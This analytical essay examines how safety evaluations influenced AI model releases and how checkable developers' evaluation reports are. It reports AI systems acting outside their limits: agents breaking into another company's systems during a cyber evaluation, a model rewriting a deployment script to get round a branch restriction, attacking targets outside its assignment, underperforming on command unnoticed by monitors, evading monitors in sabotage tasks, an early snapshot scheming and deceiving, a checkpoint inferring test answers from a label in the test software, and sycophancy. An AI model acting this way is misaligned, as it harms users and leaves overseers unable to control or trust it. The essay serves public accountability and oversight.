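OpenAI published much more about GPT-6 Astra. On August 7, it announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber ability, expanded its testing, and told the White House that it planned to delay the release, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*. Three days later, Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggested this might be the first public example of a leading developer slowing a model specifically because of cyber concerns. OpenAI had already said it would eventually release Astra, so only the timing and safeguards remained undecided.

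A model reaches the Critical threshold in cybersecurity if it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected, important systems and build working attacks on them without human help. It also reaches the threshold if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target, given only a broad goal.

OpenAI first tested Astra on ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks, and it scored 100%. But a model might do well on such a test because its training data included the flaws or other people's attacks on them. OpenAI therefore built a new test from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. Astra still ran code of its choice much more often than Sol, while writing far less text. It also found and used two previously unreported flaws, which are better evidence of ability than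 the perfect score because it couldn't have memorized them.

Experts then worked with Astra to attack a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. Astra built an attack that took control of the browser when it opened a web page, escaped the browser's protective sandbox and ran commands on the computer. It also combined several flaws in the operating system to give an ordinary user's account full control. OpenAI concluded that Astra met the threshold and announced this on September 1.

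These results are impressive, but they alone don't show that the model met the definition. The first part requires success against "many" systems, while OpenAI described one browser and one operating system, and experts led those assessments. Someone had to judge whether the ability would carry over to other targets. OpenAI chose the more cautious reading, which was also more expensive for the company.

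OpenAI also tested the safeguards with a set of jailbreaks, which are prompts that try to trick a model into helping with forbidden requests. Astra refused 91.5% of requests for cyber help, and Sol refused 59%. Attackers can try again after a refusal. If attempts were independent, five of them would give an attacker a 36% chance of at least one success against Astra, compared with 93% against Sol. Real attempts aren't independent, and classifiers and account monitoring should stop some of those that get through. The comparison may also overstate Astra's advantage. OpenAI explains that the prompts in its fixed jailbreak tests came from attacks designed to break earlier models, so those models should be expected to score lower. To check that Astra hadn't just learned to resist familiar attacks, OpenAI took half the prompts from an attacking model that it had kept out of training.

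OpenAI also had to show that Astra wouldn't do harm on its own initiative. Part of the evidence came from the ExploitGym test with planted flags. Sol attacked the flags in about 56% of runs, and Astra attacked them in none. OpenAI built the test after the Hugging Face incident, in which OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems during a cyber evaluation. The system card warns that the test covers only two planted services in unusually hard tasks.

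A broader test put the models in simulated workplaces with email, web browsers and sales software. Astra caused an unwanted outcome, such as a data leak or an unapproved purchase, in 3.4% of cases, compared with 18.8% for Sol. With the default instructions about asking for confirmation, the rates were 3.0% and 8.0%. Those instructions already prevented many of Sol's mistakes, so the improvement for users was smaller than the first two rates suggest.

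OpenAI also took 54,218 past coding tasks from its own staff and had each model produce the next step. An automated monitor flagged 34 of Astra's responses as serious misbehaviour and 73 of Sol's. In one of the flagged Astra responses, a user had asked it to deploy emergency changes from an unreviewed branch of the code. The system allowed deployment only from the main branch, so Astra rewrote the script to allow an exception. Astra's written reasoning showed awareness that it might be in a test in 9.6% of the tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol. When OpenAI excluded tasks where either model showed this awareness, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol.

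Some results were worse than before. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on release day, acknowledges that Astra's written reasoning had become less useful for catching misbehaviour. When testers told the model to do badly on purpose, it could do so without the monitors noticing, and it sometimes evaded them in sabotage tasks. The UK AI Security Institute also saw Astra attack targets outside its assignment in simulated cyber tests. OpenAI went ahead with the release because its alignment tests showed that Astra was more likely than Sol to respect restrictions. A model that is better at recognising tests and hiding its reasoning could also look better in alignment tests, which weakens that argument. OpenAI didn't rely on that argument alone, and extended the monitoring it used internally to all external use of Astra with tools.

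OpenAI released Astra on September 3, two days after announcing that it had designated the model Critical. When it made the announcement, it had already concluded that its safeguards were good enough. It still held back some of the model's abilities. At first, only a small group of testers could use Astra for advanced cybersecurity work, and other defenders were to get access later through a programme called Daybreak Blue. OpenAI expected the version everyone else got to interrupt some legitimate work. It is hard to tell how long the tests delayed the launch, because OpenAI had never announced a release date.

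### Limited: Claude Mythos Preview, then Fable 5

Anthropic went further in April 2026, when it announced Claude Mythos Preview but did not make it generally available, citing the model's ability to find and exploit software flaws. In one of Anthropic's tests, models tried to turn flaws in Firefox's JavaScript engine into working attacks. Claude Opus 4.6 had succeeded twice in several hundred attempts, and Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times. Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave the model to selected organisations so they could repair their software before attackers had similar tools.

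Anthropic's policy didn't require this restriction, because none of its four thresholds concerns hacking, so a capability test affected the release without a formal trigger. The research organisation Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) and found a real jump in the ability to exploit flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but couldn't tell whether the model was much better at finding them in practice. The restriction makes most sense as a response to the model's ability to exploit flaws. Many flaws are already public and unrepaired, and a model that can quickly turn them into attacks is dangerous even if it never finds a new one.

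On June 9, about two months later, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to everyone. The US government then kept it off the market for nearly three weeks. Fable 5's safeguards sent some requests to a weaker model. Anthropic's Dianne Penn told Axios that the company was being "deliberately more conservative" with that release.

Anthropic might also have restricted Mythos Preview to a few customers because it lacked the computing power to offer such a large, expensive model widely, or because a select group of customers is good publicity. Those motives explain the form of the later release less well. Anthropic's safeguards singled out dangerous requests, but a company that wanted only to save computing power would also send ordinary requests to a weaker model, since they make up most of its traffic.

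### Released under stricter safeguards: Claude Opus 4

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 on May 22, 2025, its policy sorted models into "AI Safety Levels", each with its own required protections. All its earlier models had been at level 2. Level 3 was for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic applied the level 3 protections to Opus 4 because it could no longer rule out that the model had this ability, though it hadn't established that it did.

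One of the main tests was a trial in which people drafted plans for acquiring a biological weapon. Those who had only the internet scored 25% on average, and those who also had Opus 4 scored 63%, about 2.5 times as much. In its system card, Anthropic treated a ratio of up to 2.8 as an acceptable risk and 5 or more as significant. Opus 4 was below both thresholds, but Anthropic thought the result too close for comfort, given the small groups and large margins of error, so it changed the safeguards.

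The new protections, which most users would rarely have noticed, included classifiers that monitored conversations in real time and blocked help with such weapons. They also included more than 100 security controls, such as limits on how fast data could leave Anthropic's systems, which would make the weights harder to steal.

An earlier test led to changes in the model before there was a release to delay, so its effect can't be seen from the launch alone. Apollo Research found that an early snapshot of Opus 4 schemed and deceived so often that Apollo advised against releasing it, even inside Anthropic. Anthropic attributed the behaviour largely to the snapshot's willingness to follow harmful instructions, which it reduced in later training. It judged that the final version had the problem to a lesser degree.

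### Postponed: OpenAI's open-weight model

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI was preparing its first open-weight language model in several years and had already delayed the launch once. On July 12, a week before the new date, its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced another delay. PhoneArena's *ChatGPT creator's next big thing is stuck in limbo* (2025) reports that Altman said OpenAI needed time to run more safety tests and review high-risk areas, and didn't know how long this would take. His reason was that once the weights are out, "they can't be pulled back", a remark The Hans India's *Sam Altman Confirms Indefinite Delay of OpenAI’s Open-Source Model Over Safety* also quotes.

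Altman didn't mention a bad result. OpenAI delayed the model to get test results, so this case is evidence that the company took testing seriously, but not that any finding changed its decision about the release.

OpenAI released two models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, on August 5. Eric Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI described the main extra test in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025). Acting as a skilled, well-funded attacker, they trained the larger model to be as good as possible at biology and hacking. It still did worse than o3, a closed-weight OpenAI model that was below the High threshold in both areas. It might have slightly increased what people could do in biology compared with other open-weight models. OpenAI concluded that the release was acceptable.

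The delay may have had other causes, though the evidence for them is thin. Samaa TV noted that the Chinese company Moonshot launched Kimi K2, a strong open-weight model, on the same day as Altman's announcement. OpenAI may have wanted to improve its own model before people compared the two, but a shared date is weak evidence of that. Unnamed sources told Analytics Insight that a research breakthrough had also contributed. Altman had given a similar reason for the first delay, in June, so the sources may have been repeating an old explanation. OpenAI published a demanding test three weeks later, so at least part of the time clearly went into the work Altman had described.

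### Released despite unease: the GPT-4o update

An April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, is a contrasting example. OpenAI combined several changes meant to make the model more helpful. One used people's thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers as an additional reward in training.

Before the launch, the results of OpenAI's standard tests looked good. The company also ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small share of users while the rest kept the old one, and those who got it seemed to like it. But some of OpenAI's expert testers, who spend time talking to each new model, reported that the model's behaviour felt "slightly off". They didn't identify the problem as sycophancy, the habit of telling people what they want to hear, and OpenAI's launch process had no test for it.

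OpenAI gave more weight to good test results than to vague doubts about the update, and rolled it out on April 24 and 25. Users soon posted examples of ChatGPT praising bad ideas and supporting people in risky decisions, such as stopping their medication. On the night of April 27, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery. The next day it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

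OpenAI published a short explanation on April 29 and a longer one, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, on May 2. OpenAI believed that the new reward had weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check, and admitted that launching the update had been "the wrong call". The update had no system card of its own, so outsiders learned about the testers' doubts only after the failure, and might never have learned of them without the public complaints.

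Test results influenced this release, but in the wrong direction. The A/B test measured whether people liked the model, and people often like flattery, at least for a few days, so a model could score better by being more sycophantic. The standard tests didn't correct for this because they didn't measure sycophancy.

Before launching the update, OpenAI could reasonably have asked the testers what bothered them and spent a few days building a test for it. The update wasn't urgent, and a short delay would have done OpenAI little harm. This case doesn't show that OpenAI should stop a launch whenever a tester feels uneasy, because testers may have had similar doubts about updates that turned out well. OpenAI hasn't published how often that happens.

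Afterwards, OpenAI promised to treat problems such as deception, unreliability and bad personality as reasons to block a launch, even if the evidence was only qualitative. It also planned to add sycophancy to its tests and to let some users try new versions early. Sixteen months later, it cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra because of deception and unauthorised action.

### Did the results cause the decisions?

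In five of these cases, the developer held back a release or added protections and said it did so for safety. These may not all be successes for testing, because a company that cancels a model after a bad result may have had another reason for cancelling it.

Suppose a developer considers 20 models for release in a year. Tests find serious problems in eight, and the developer drops four of those. It also drops six of the twelve that did well, because they are too expensive to run or not much better than the last model. It has dropped half of each group, so models with bad results were no more likely to be dropped than the others. If the developer announces only the four cancellations that followed bad results, testing will appear to have decided which models were released.

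To measure the effect, people would need to know about all 20 models, and companies seldom publish reports on the ones they drop. Fortune (2026) mentions an unreleased OpenAI model that played a key role in the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI deactivated it after a real attack, not a routine test, and had not publicly named it by September. Because of the missing cases, the public record could understate or overstate the effect. Developers may quietly retrain or abandon many models after bad results, which would mean tests matter more than the record suggests. They may also release many models with equally bad results and say nothing unless something goes wrong.

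Companies also choose how to describe their decisions. In August, Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were taking different public positions on slowing down while both prepared to sell shares to the public. Beaumont noted that OpenAI confirmed the cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra the evening before its developer conference and a White House meeting with AI executives. On the same day, according to Bao, Florida's attorney general asked a court to stop OpenAI from developing new models without outside safeguards. OpenAI therefore had reason to look careful that day. It also had less to lose by canceling than it would have had a month earlier, since it had just released GPT-6 Astra and two smaller GPT-6 models. This doesn't show that Jain's explanation was false. The conference was an obvious place to announce a new model, so OpenAI would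 have had to decide by then anyway.

Several kinds of evidence would strengthen the claim that a test result changed a release, and the simplest is a release plan that predates the result. Zeff reported a planned October launch for GPT-6.1 Astra, and OpenAI had announced a date for its open-weight model, so both plans clearly changed. For GPT-6 Astra, the public has only OpenAI's word that there was a delay.

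A rule written before the result is even better evidence, because the company can't have invented it afterwards. OpenAI's framework already required stronger safeguards for a Critical model before anyone tested Astra. Anthropic's policy already required level 3 protections when the company couldn't rule out that its model had reached the threshold. For GPT-6.1 Astra, OpenAI had promised in May 2025 to block launches over deception, but it hasn't published how much deception would block one.

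Comparisons between similar models help to rule out other causes. Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 on the same day as Opus 4, so both models faced the same competitors. In the weapons-planning trial, people with Sonnet 4 scored about 1.7 times as high as those with only the internet, and Anthropic left that model at level 2. The two models had different test results and were given different safeguards. The comparison isn't perfect, because Opus 4 was also larger and more expensive, but it is hard to think of a commercial reason for adding weapons classifiers only to Opus 4.

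A fix followed by a second test is also good evidence that test results changed a release. When SecureBio reported weak refusals in GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI supplied a corrected version within days, and it passed the same test. The fix addressed exactly the weakness SecureBio had found, and OpenAI had little other reason to make it then.

It is hard to separate the effect of GPT-6 Astra's test result from that of the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI staff told a security conference that the company was slowing its testing to improve security. According to Axios, this was a few days before the August 7 announcement, so the general slowdown began before the finding about Astra was public. OpenAI links a narrower measure to that finding. On August 7, it extended its monitoring requirement, which had covered training and evaluations that involved tools, to everything Astra did with tools. OpenAI estimates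 that this monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers. The test result probably led to the extended requirement and the limits on advanced cyber access at launch, but how much it contributed to the wider delay is much less certain.

This evidence links test results to release decisions most clearly for Opus 4's safeguards and the extra conditions on GPT-6 Astra. The link is probable for GPT-6.1 Astra and Mythos Preview, and weakest for the open-weight model, for which no particular finding is known. Developers have mostly used test results to decide how to release a model. The only evidence that a result decided whether to release one at all comes from GPT-6.1 Astra and the restriction on Mythos Preview.

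An auditor could learn more from a developer's internal documents: the launch plan written before testing, the staff's report on the results, the advice to executives, and a dated record of the decision that includes the commercial arguments. The auditor would need the same documents for launches that went ahead, to see whether equally bad results had led to different decisions. OpenAI could also publish GPT-6.1 Astra's scores on the deception and authorisation tests beside those of GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, along with the level it had required.

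## Who learns what from a report, and when?

OpenAI's executives had seen GPT-6.1 Astra's test results when they cancelled the model, but the public still has no scores. Typically, the people who can change a release see the results beforehand, and nearly everyone else sees a shorter version on release day or later.

| Reader | Version seen | When it arrives | Decision it can inform |
|---|---|---|---|
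| Company leaders and safety boards | Internal reports and results | Before release, though some boards hear only after the decision | Release, limit, delay or cancel |
| Developer's staff | From full results to a lightly edited report, depending on role | During testing, or once the report is final | Fix the model, object, report a broken promise |
| Government testers | Often the model itself, plus confidential briefings | Often before release | Ask for changes or a limited release, warn industry |
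| Business customers | System card | Release day, or earlier for preview partners | Adopt the model or not, add safeguards |
| Independent researchers | Public reports, occasionally a private version | Usually release day or later | Which claims to check, what to test next |
| Journalists and campaigners | Public reports, plus whatever sources tell them | Usually release day | What to publicise or demand |
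| Investors | Public reports and share prospectuses | Release day, or when shares go on sale | Buy, sell or question management |
| Insurers | Public reports, plus what a client discloses | Release day, or when a client seeks cover | Whether to offer cover, and at what price |
| Rival developers | Public reports | Release day | Their own safeguards and pace |
| Ordinary users | Mostly news and summaries | Release day or later | Which model to use, and for what |
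| Would-be attackers | Public reports | Release day | Which model to try to misuse |

Developers sometimes share news with selected outsiders early. OpenAI told Axios before the public that it was slowing GPT-6 Astra. But a journalist told this way gets the company's conclusion without the data behind it.

Detailed outside reviews can arrive months after the report they assess. Anthropic published its August 2026 risk report on August 14, covering models up to July 15. METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) on October 20 and its review of the section on automated research on November 5. By then the findings described models from almost four months earlier, and Anthropic had since released Fable 5.1.

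Some models are not planned for release. The August report disclosed an internal model, "Model 2", that Anthropic had no plans to release, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Anyone who reads only system cards would not learn about such a model, even if its developer were already using it to help build the next one.

### What late information is good for

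A business can still decide whether to adopt a model after its release, and it may care more about how often the safeguards interrupt honest work than about a virology score. According to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026), OpenAI warned that Astra's safeguards might slow, pause or stop legitimate tasks. Anthropic announced that its new models would intervene in 85% fewer medical or biology questions, and that some users would see roughly 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session. A medical software company could use those figures immediately, but they don't show whether the safeguards became more accurate or just less strict, which someone worried about weapons would want to know.

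Customers can also use a report to set their own safeguards. In OpenAI's simulated workplaces, the default instructions about asking for confirmation prevented more than half of GPT-5.6 Sol's unwanted outcomes. After reading that result, a company using Sol with its own instructions could have added similar ones, though it would have had to test them. Pan argues in *What Your Vendor's Model Card Doesn't Tell You* that developers rarely specify the instructions they used in benchmark tests, so a customer may learn little from a published score about how the same model will perform in the customer's own product. Pan recommends that each team keep its own record of how a model behaves.

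Readers can also compare a developer's reports over time. Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models "very low" in February 2026 and "low" in August. A rating can also stay the same while the evidence for it weakens. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary for security specialists, points out that the rating for automated research stayed at "low" although Anthropic's best task-based tests of it had saturated, meaning that models scored too close to the maximum for the tests to tell them apart.

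Finally, late information helps people hold a company to its earlier statements. Anthropic introduced classifiers against biological weapons with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. Fifteen months later, it disclosed that until April 2026 those classifiers had not covered its contractors' conversations with its models, about 133 million of them. Contractors are probably less dangerous than the general public, but this was still a large gap in a protection that Anthropic had presented as central to the launch. Anthropic's policy commits it to maintain the protections described in its risk reports, or to track and report noteworthy deviations. Readers could hardly have found this gap themselves, so they depended on Anthropic to notice and disclose it.

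### A worked example: the Mythos Preview claims

When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026, most outsiders couldn't use the model. In *What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*, Marcus quoted a sceptic who thought it "smells overhyped" and complained that Anthropic hadn't made clear what part humans played in finding the security flaws. About nine weeks later, Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) tried to answer its title question from public evidence.

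Epoch AI first separated finding unknown flaws in software from exploiting a known flaw, for example by working out an input that lets an attacker run commands. Anthropic had announced the two abilities together, and many of the available tests measured exploitation.

The researchers combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks into one index and compared each model with the trend since early 2025. Mythos Preview was seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5 months. The size of Mythos Preview's lead is therefore quite uncertain, but it was ahead of the trend even at the low end of the interval.

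Epoch AI first had to adjust some of the raw scores. ExploitGym contains 898 flaws, but its creators estimated privately that only 60% to 70% of them allow the attack that the test requires. Epoch AI therefore treated exploiting 65% of the flaws as a perfect score. A model that exploited 292 flaws would score 33% on the original scale and 50% on the adjusted one. The researchers reported that setting the maximum anywhere from 50% up would have led to the same conclusion.

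They also explained why some people had seen no difference between Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. Some testers had used an early checkpoint of Mythos Preview, which was about as good as GPT-5.5. Anthropic's partners received a much stronger version in April. Several of the first tests were also nearly saturated, and newer tests such as ExploitBench and ExploitGym showed larger gaps.

The evidence about finding flaws was much harder to interpret. Models had already saturated every suitable public benchmark, so Epoch AI counted the serious flaws recorded for 21 notable organisations. The total was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. Partners also praised the model. Mozilla, for example, considered it as good as elite security researchers.

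But Anthropic was giving its partners up to $100 million in credits to look for flaws, so people were probably searching much harder than before. Suppose an organisation goes from finding 100 serious flaws a month to finding 362, but also spends 3.62 times as much on the search. Each flaw then costs as much to find as it did with the older tools. The rise would be real and useful, but it wouldn't show that the new model was better at finding flaws.

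There was some evidence that older models were already good at this. AISLE, a startup, found that even some small open models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased, although recognising a flaw may be much easier than finding it in a large codebase. In curl, a heavily audited code library, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. This is a poor result, but other AI tools had reportedly already searched curl, so there may have been little left to find. Epoch AI concluded that Mythos Preview's practical advantage probably lay more in raising fewer false alarms and better judging which flaws were serious.

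A better test would give Mythos Preview and an older model the same budget and the same unfamiliar code, but outsiders without access to Mythos Preview couldn't run this test. They also had trouble using some of the results testers published. The UK AI Security Institute reported that the model completed "Cooling Tower", a simulated network attack, in 3 of 10 attempts, but gave no average score, so Epoch AI had to leave the result out of its index. Quinn reported for the news site Digit that the institute's tests also couldn't show whether the model could meaningfully attack well-defended systems.

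Epoch AI published its review on June 11, two days after the general release of Claude Fable 5. This was too late to affect either the release or the earlier restriction on Mythos Preview. The review was still useful to people defending software, because it gave them good reason to think they would soon have to repair known flaws much faster.

### Who has acted on a report?

Reuters' *Bessent, Powell warned bank CEOs about Anthropic model risks, sources say* (2026) reported that the US Treasury Secretary and the chair of the Federal Reserve met bank chiefs to warn them about Mythos Preview on the day it was announced. The officials probably knew about the model beforehand, since they could hardly have arranged the meeting after reading that day's system card. The meeting was easier to arrange because many of the executives were already in Washington for another event, according to Bloomberg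 Government's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026).

The warning then reached other companies through their advisers and regulators. On April 15 the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell sent clients a memo, *Treasury Secretary and Federal Reserve Chair Warn Bank CEOs About Cybersecurity Risks* (2026). On April 30 APRA, which supervises Australian banks, insurers and pension funds, named Claude Mythos in a letter about AI risks. On May 15 the Bank of England, the Treasury and the FCA, Britain's financial conduct regulator, told firms that leading models could already do more in cybersecurity than a skilled practitioner.

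There is much less evidence of what the banks then did. According to iTnews' *ASIC, APRA among regulators monitoring Anthropic's Mythos*, Hong Kong's banking regulator said some banks were "assessing additional mitigation measures". This suggests the news influenced their plans, but the statement doesn't identify the banks, the measures or the findings that prompted them. The security teams in Project Glasswing did search their software and repair flaws, but they had the model itself, so they might have done the same without reading its system card.

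No business customer appears to have said publicly that it rejected a model, or added a particular safeguard, because of an evaluation report. Some may do so without saying it, since companies rarely explain how they chose a supplier. Customers also influence developers after using a model. Anthropic designed its September update partly to answer complaints that the earlier version cost too much and refused too many legitimate requests.

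For investors, the most detailed document is the prospectus for Anthropic's 2026 share offering. Anthropic gave US regulators a confidential draft on June 1, and the prospectus became public on October 26. Its risk section is about 69,800 words long, compared with 15,600 for Meta's (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*).

Some of those risks come from the same kinds of findings as a system card. Anthropic told investors that its most capable models could meaningfully help people trying to make chemical or biological weapons. ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026) reported that the company also described its safeguards as "incomplete" and admitted that people had already got around some of them. The most important warning for readers of evaluation reports was that the company's ability to measure alignment "may decline" because models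 had become better at concealing their objectives or behaviour. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) was among the articles that highlighted this warning.

Companies that sell shares have legal reasons to mention everything that might go wrong, so the length of the list isn't good evidence of how worried Anthropic is. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) thought the company had played down both the danger and its willingness to pay for safety to sound like a normal business.

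Investors who acted on these disclosures are also hard to find. Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky*, an interview with an analyst at PitchBook, discusses models "going rogue" as a risk for shareholders, but that doesn't show that anyone sold because of it. Investors' reactions to financial news are easier to trace. Mowshowitz estimated from prediction markets that Anthropic's value fell about 4% after the company reported disappointing revenue growth. Nobody seems to have documented a similar reaction to a test result.

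The evidence about insurers is weaker still. Anthropic, a developer rather than an insurer, warned that a catastrophe caused by AI could exceed what any single insurer, and perhaps the whole industry, could cover. No insurer appears to have explained publicly how an evaluation report changed its prices or led it to refuse cover.

### Why developers withhold findings

Anthropic's policy lists four reasons for removing material from a public risk report: legal obligations (including national security restrictions), trade secrets, public safety, and privacy. The company promises to acknowledge each redaction and aims to justify it briefly.

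The public safety argument for withholding a finding is strongest when attackers could use the finding as instructions. If testers discover a prompt that gets past a biology classifier, publishing it would help attackers immediately. But withholding it also keeps it from researchers who want to check whether the fix works. Delaying publication can sometimes solve this problem. SecureBio published its finding about weak refusals in GPT-6.2 Astra after OpenAI had corrected them, so readers learned about the failure without users being exposed to it.

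Secrecy for national security mostly disadvantages people outside government. The US government and developers have a voluntary process for reviewing models, but haven't published its details. When officials raise no objection to a release, customers and researchers can't tell which dangers those officials looked for.

Trade secrets are harder to judge, because a finding that would help a rival may also be the one that readers most need. Anthropic wrote publicly in August that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just under two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered a figure above two plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators and suggested that "roughly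 two" would have told readers more. Anthropic's threshold for automated research includes a doubling in the rate of AI progress, so the public wording made the company seem more clearly below that threshold than its own analysis did.

METR's later study of the same subject, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), faced much heavier restrictions. Anthropic allowed METR to share its main conclusions about risk but removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying the material could speed up other developers. METR listed what it could and couldn't discuss, so readers could at least see where the gaps were. Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

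Anthropic could have vetoed the whole review by Jurkovic and colleagues, but it removed nothing. The review covered misalignment and drew only on the internal risk report, which probably contained less that a competitor could use. If that is why Anthropic removed nothing, commercial secrecy will hide more evidence about how fast AI is improving AI than about any other topic, and that is already where Anthropic's threshold is hardest to apply.

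Independent researchers and investors lose most from this kind of secrecy because they can't reconstruct the missing evidence. A business customer can at least test a released model on its own work. Rivals also lose, as Anthropic intends, but when they are equally secretive, Anthropic has more trouble telling when its own promises to delay apply.

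## How complete and checkable are the published reports?

Most readers can see only the public report. Before they accept a claim such as "this model is below the threshold", they need to know which version of the model the developer tested, how hard it tried to draw out the model's abilities, and how many trials it ran. They also need a margin of error, the scores of people or earlier models on the same test, the score that would have been worrying, and the reasoning that leads from the model's score to the conclusion.

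Leaving out even one result can mislead readers. OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra 60 multiple-choice questions about laboratory skills that people usually learn through hands-on work. Astra scored 63%, well below OpenAI's threshold of 80%, but it had refused many of the questions. When OpenAI counted every refusal as a correct answer, the score rose to 90%. OpenAI published both figures. A reader who saw only the first would have thought that Astra was comfortably below the threshold.

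### Checking one claim

In the same system card, OpenAI concluded from five tests that Astra had not reached its High threshold for AI self-improvement. In the test OpenAI discussed most fully, Astra had to fix 41 real bugs from the company's research experiments, each of which had taken experienced researchers hours or days. Astra scored 78.05%, which matches 32 of the 41.

| What a reader needs | What OpenAI wrote about the debugging test |
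|---|---|
| Model version | The model's name, but no particular checkpoint |
| Elicitation | A general statement that it tried various prompts and tools "where relevant" |
| Trials and uncertainty | 41 bugs, with no number of runs or margin of error in the text |
| Baseline | GPT-5.6 Sol, which did worse, and the time researchers had needed |
| Threshold | Astra was below it, but the text doesn't give its value |
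| Reasoning | Debugging may be an early sign of research ability, and Astra still failed on some hard bugs |

The biggest problem is that the report doesn't state OpenAI's threshold. With only 41 tasks, the Wilson interval for Astra's success rate extends up to about 88%, so Astra is clearly below the threshold if it is 95% but may have reached it if it is 80%.

OpenAI also gives little of its reasoning. An assistant that fixes 32 of 41 such bugs sounds quite close to the very good mid-career engineer in OpenAI's definition of High, so readers need to know why it doesn't meet that definition. OpenAI may have a sound answer, since debugging is only part of an engineer's job. But the text doesn't link the other four tests, which include training a small language model and entering data science competitions, to any threshold.

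OpenAI gave much better support for another claim in the card, that Astra was below the Critical threshold in biology. It used four tests, each with a published threshold, and consulted 14 outside experts on three of those thresholds. It also ran three of the tests on a helpful-only version of the model. In one test, the models predicted how well proteins from bat coronaviruses would enter mammalian cells. Astra scored 0.42 and the helpful-only version 0.45, against a threshold of 0.75. Another result was closer, at 0.528 against 0.600. OpenAI admitted that the thresholds were preliminary and mostly hard to set, but readers can see and dispute them.

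It also explained why it was retiring an older test, in which the model had to pick out which of five candidate proteins would bind to a target. The test was meant to hide how many were correct, but some interim checkpoints had inferred the number from a label in the test software that contained "single_true".

### Grading the reports

Readers can make the same kind of check with a published standard. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) proposed 28 criteria for reporting benchmark tests in chemistry and biology, after consulting 23 experts from government, universities, nonprofits and AI companies. The criteria cover everything in the list above, plus a sample question, the evidence that would have changed the developer's mind, and the time staff had to interpret the results before release. If a detail is too dangerous to publish, the developer can show it to an independent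 body and publish that body's statement instead. The criteria apply only to the reporting, so a badly designed test could still meet all of them if it were fully described.

Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) applied the standard in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* to reports on three models from spring 2025: OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They chose these reports partly because they were among the most detailed available. Two of the researchers graded most of the tests separately, and all three settled disagreements together. The companies had a chance to object.

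OpenAI at least partly met 11 of the 20 criteria that applied to one of its tests and 8 of the 22 that applied to another. Anthropic's best result was 11 of 23, and Google's was 5 of 19. None of the reports included a sample question, a full account of elicitation, or a concrete description of the evidence that would have shown its conclusion was wrong.

Google compared Gemini 2.5 Pro with earlier Gemini models but not with people. When Reed and colleagues added scores for human experts, the model appeared to beat the experts on three of the six tests and roughly match them on the other three. Matching or beating experts is much more worrying than a modest improvement on the previous Gemini.

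The problem in o3's report was the format of a virology test. OpenAI had asked the model to choose a single right answer, and o3 and its predecessor, o1, both scored 59%. SecureBio later tested both models in a harder format, which requires selecting every correct statement and no incorrect ones. o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%, so the easier format had probably hidden real progress. OpenAI's choice was understandable, because SecureBio hadn't yet published its recommended method when OpenAI wrote the report.

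OpenAI has since fixed this in its report on Astra, which used SecureBio's format and gave a threshold of 31%, OpenAI's estimate of what an expert at the 80th percentile would score. Reed and colleagues had suggested that OpenAI publish such thresholds, which it already used internally. Their study covers only three reports and one kind of test, but they had the impression that reports were becoming more detailed, and Astra's biology section supports this.

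### Proposals for standard reports

Two other proposals have confusingly similar names. *EvalCards* (Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues, 2025) proposes a short summary that a developer would attach to any general-purpose model. The summary lists the languages and input types tested, and gives each score with its benchmark, scoring method and prompts. It has separate sections for safety tests and outside risk assessments. Developers should also provide a way to challenge a claim and name the team that will respond.

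Developers have rarely adopted forms that they must fill in by hand. In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) therefore used software to collect results that developers and others had already published, put them into one format and mark what was missing. They covered about 102,000 results for 5,816 models.

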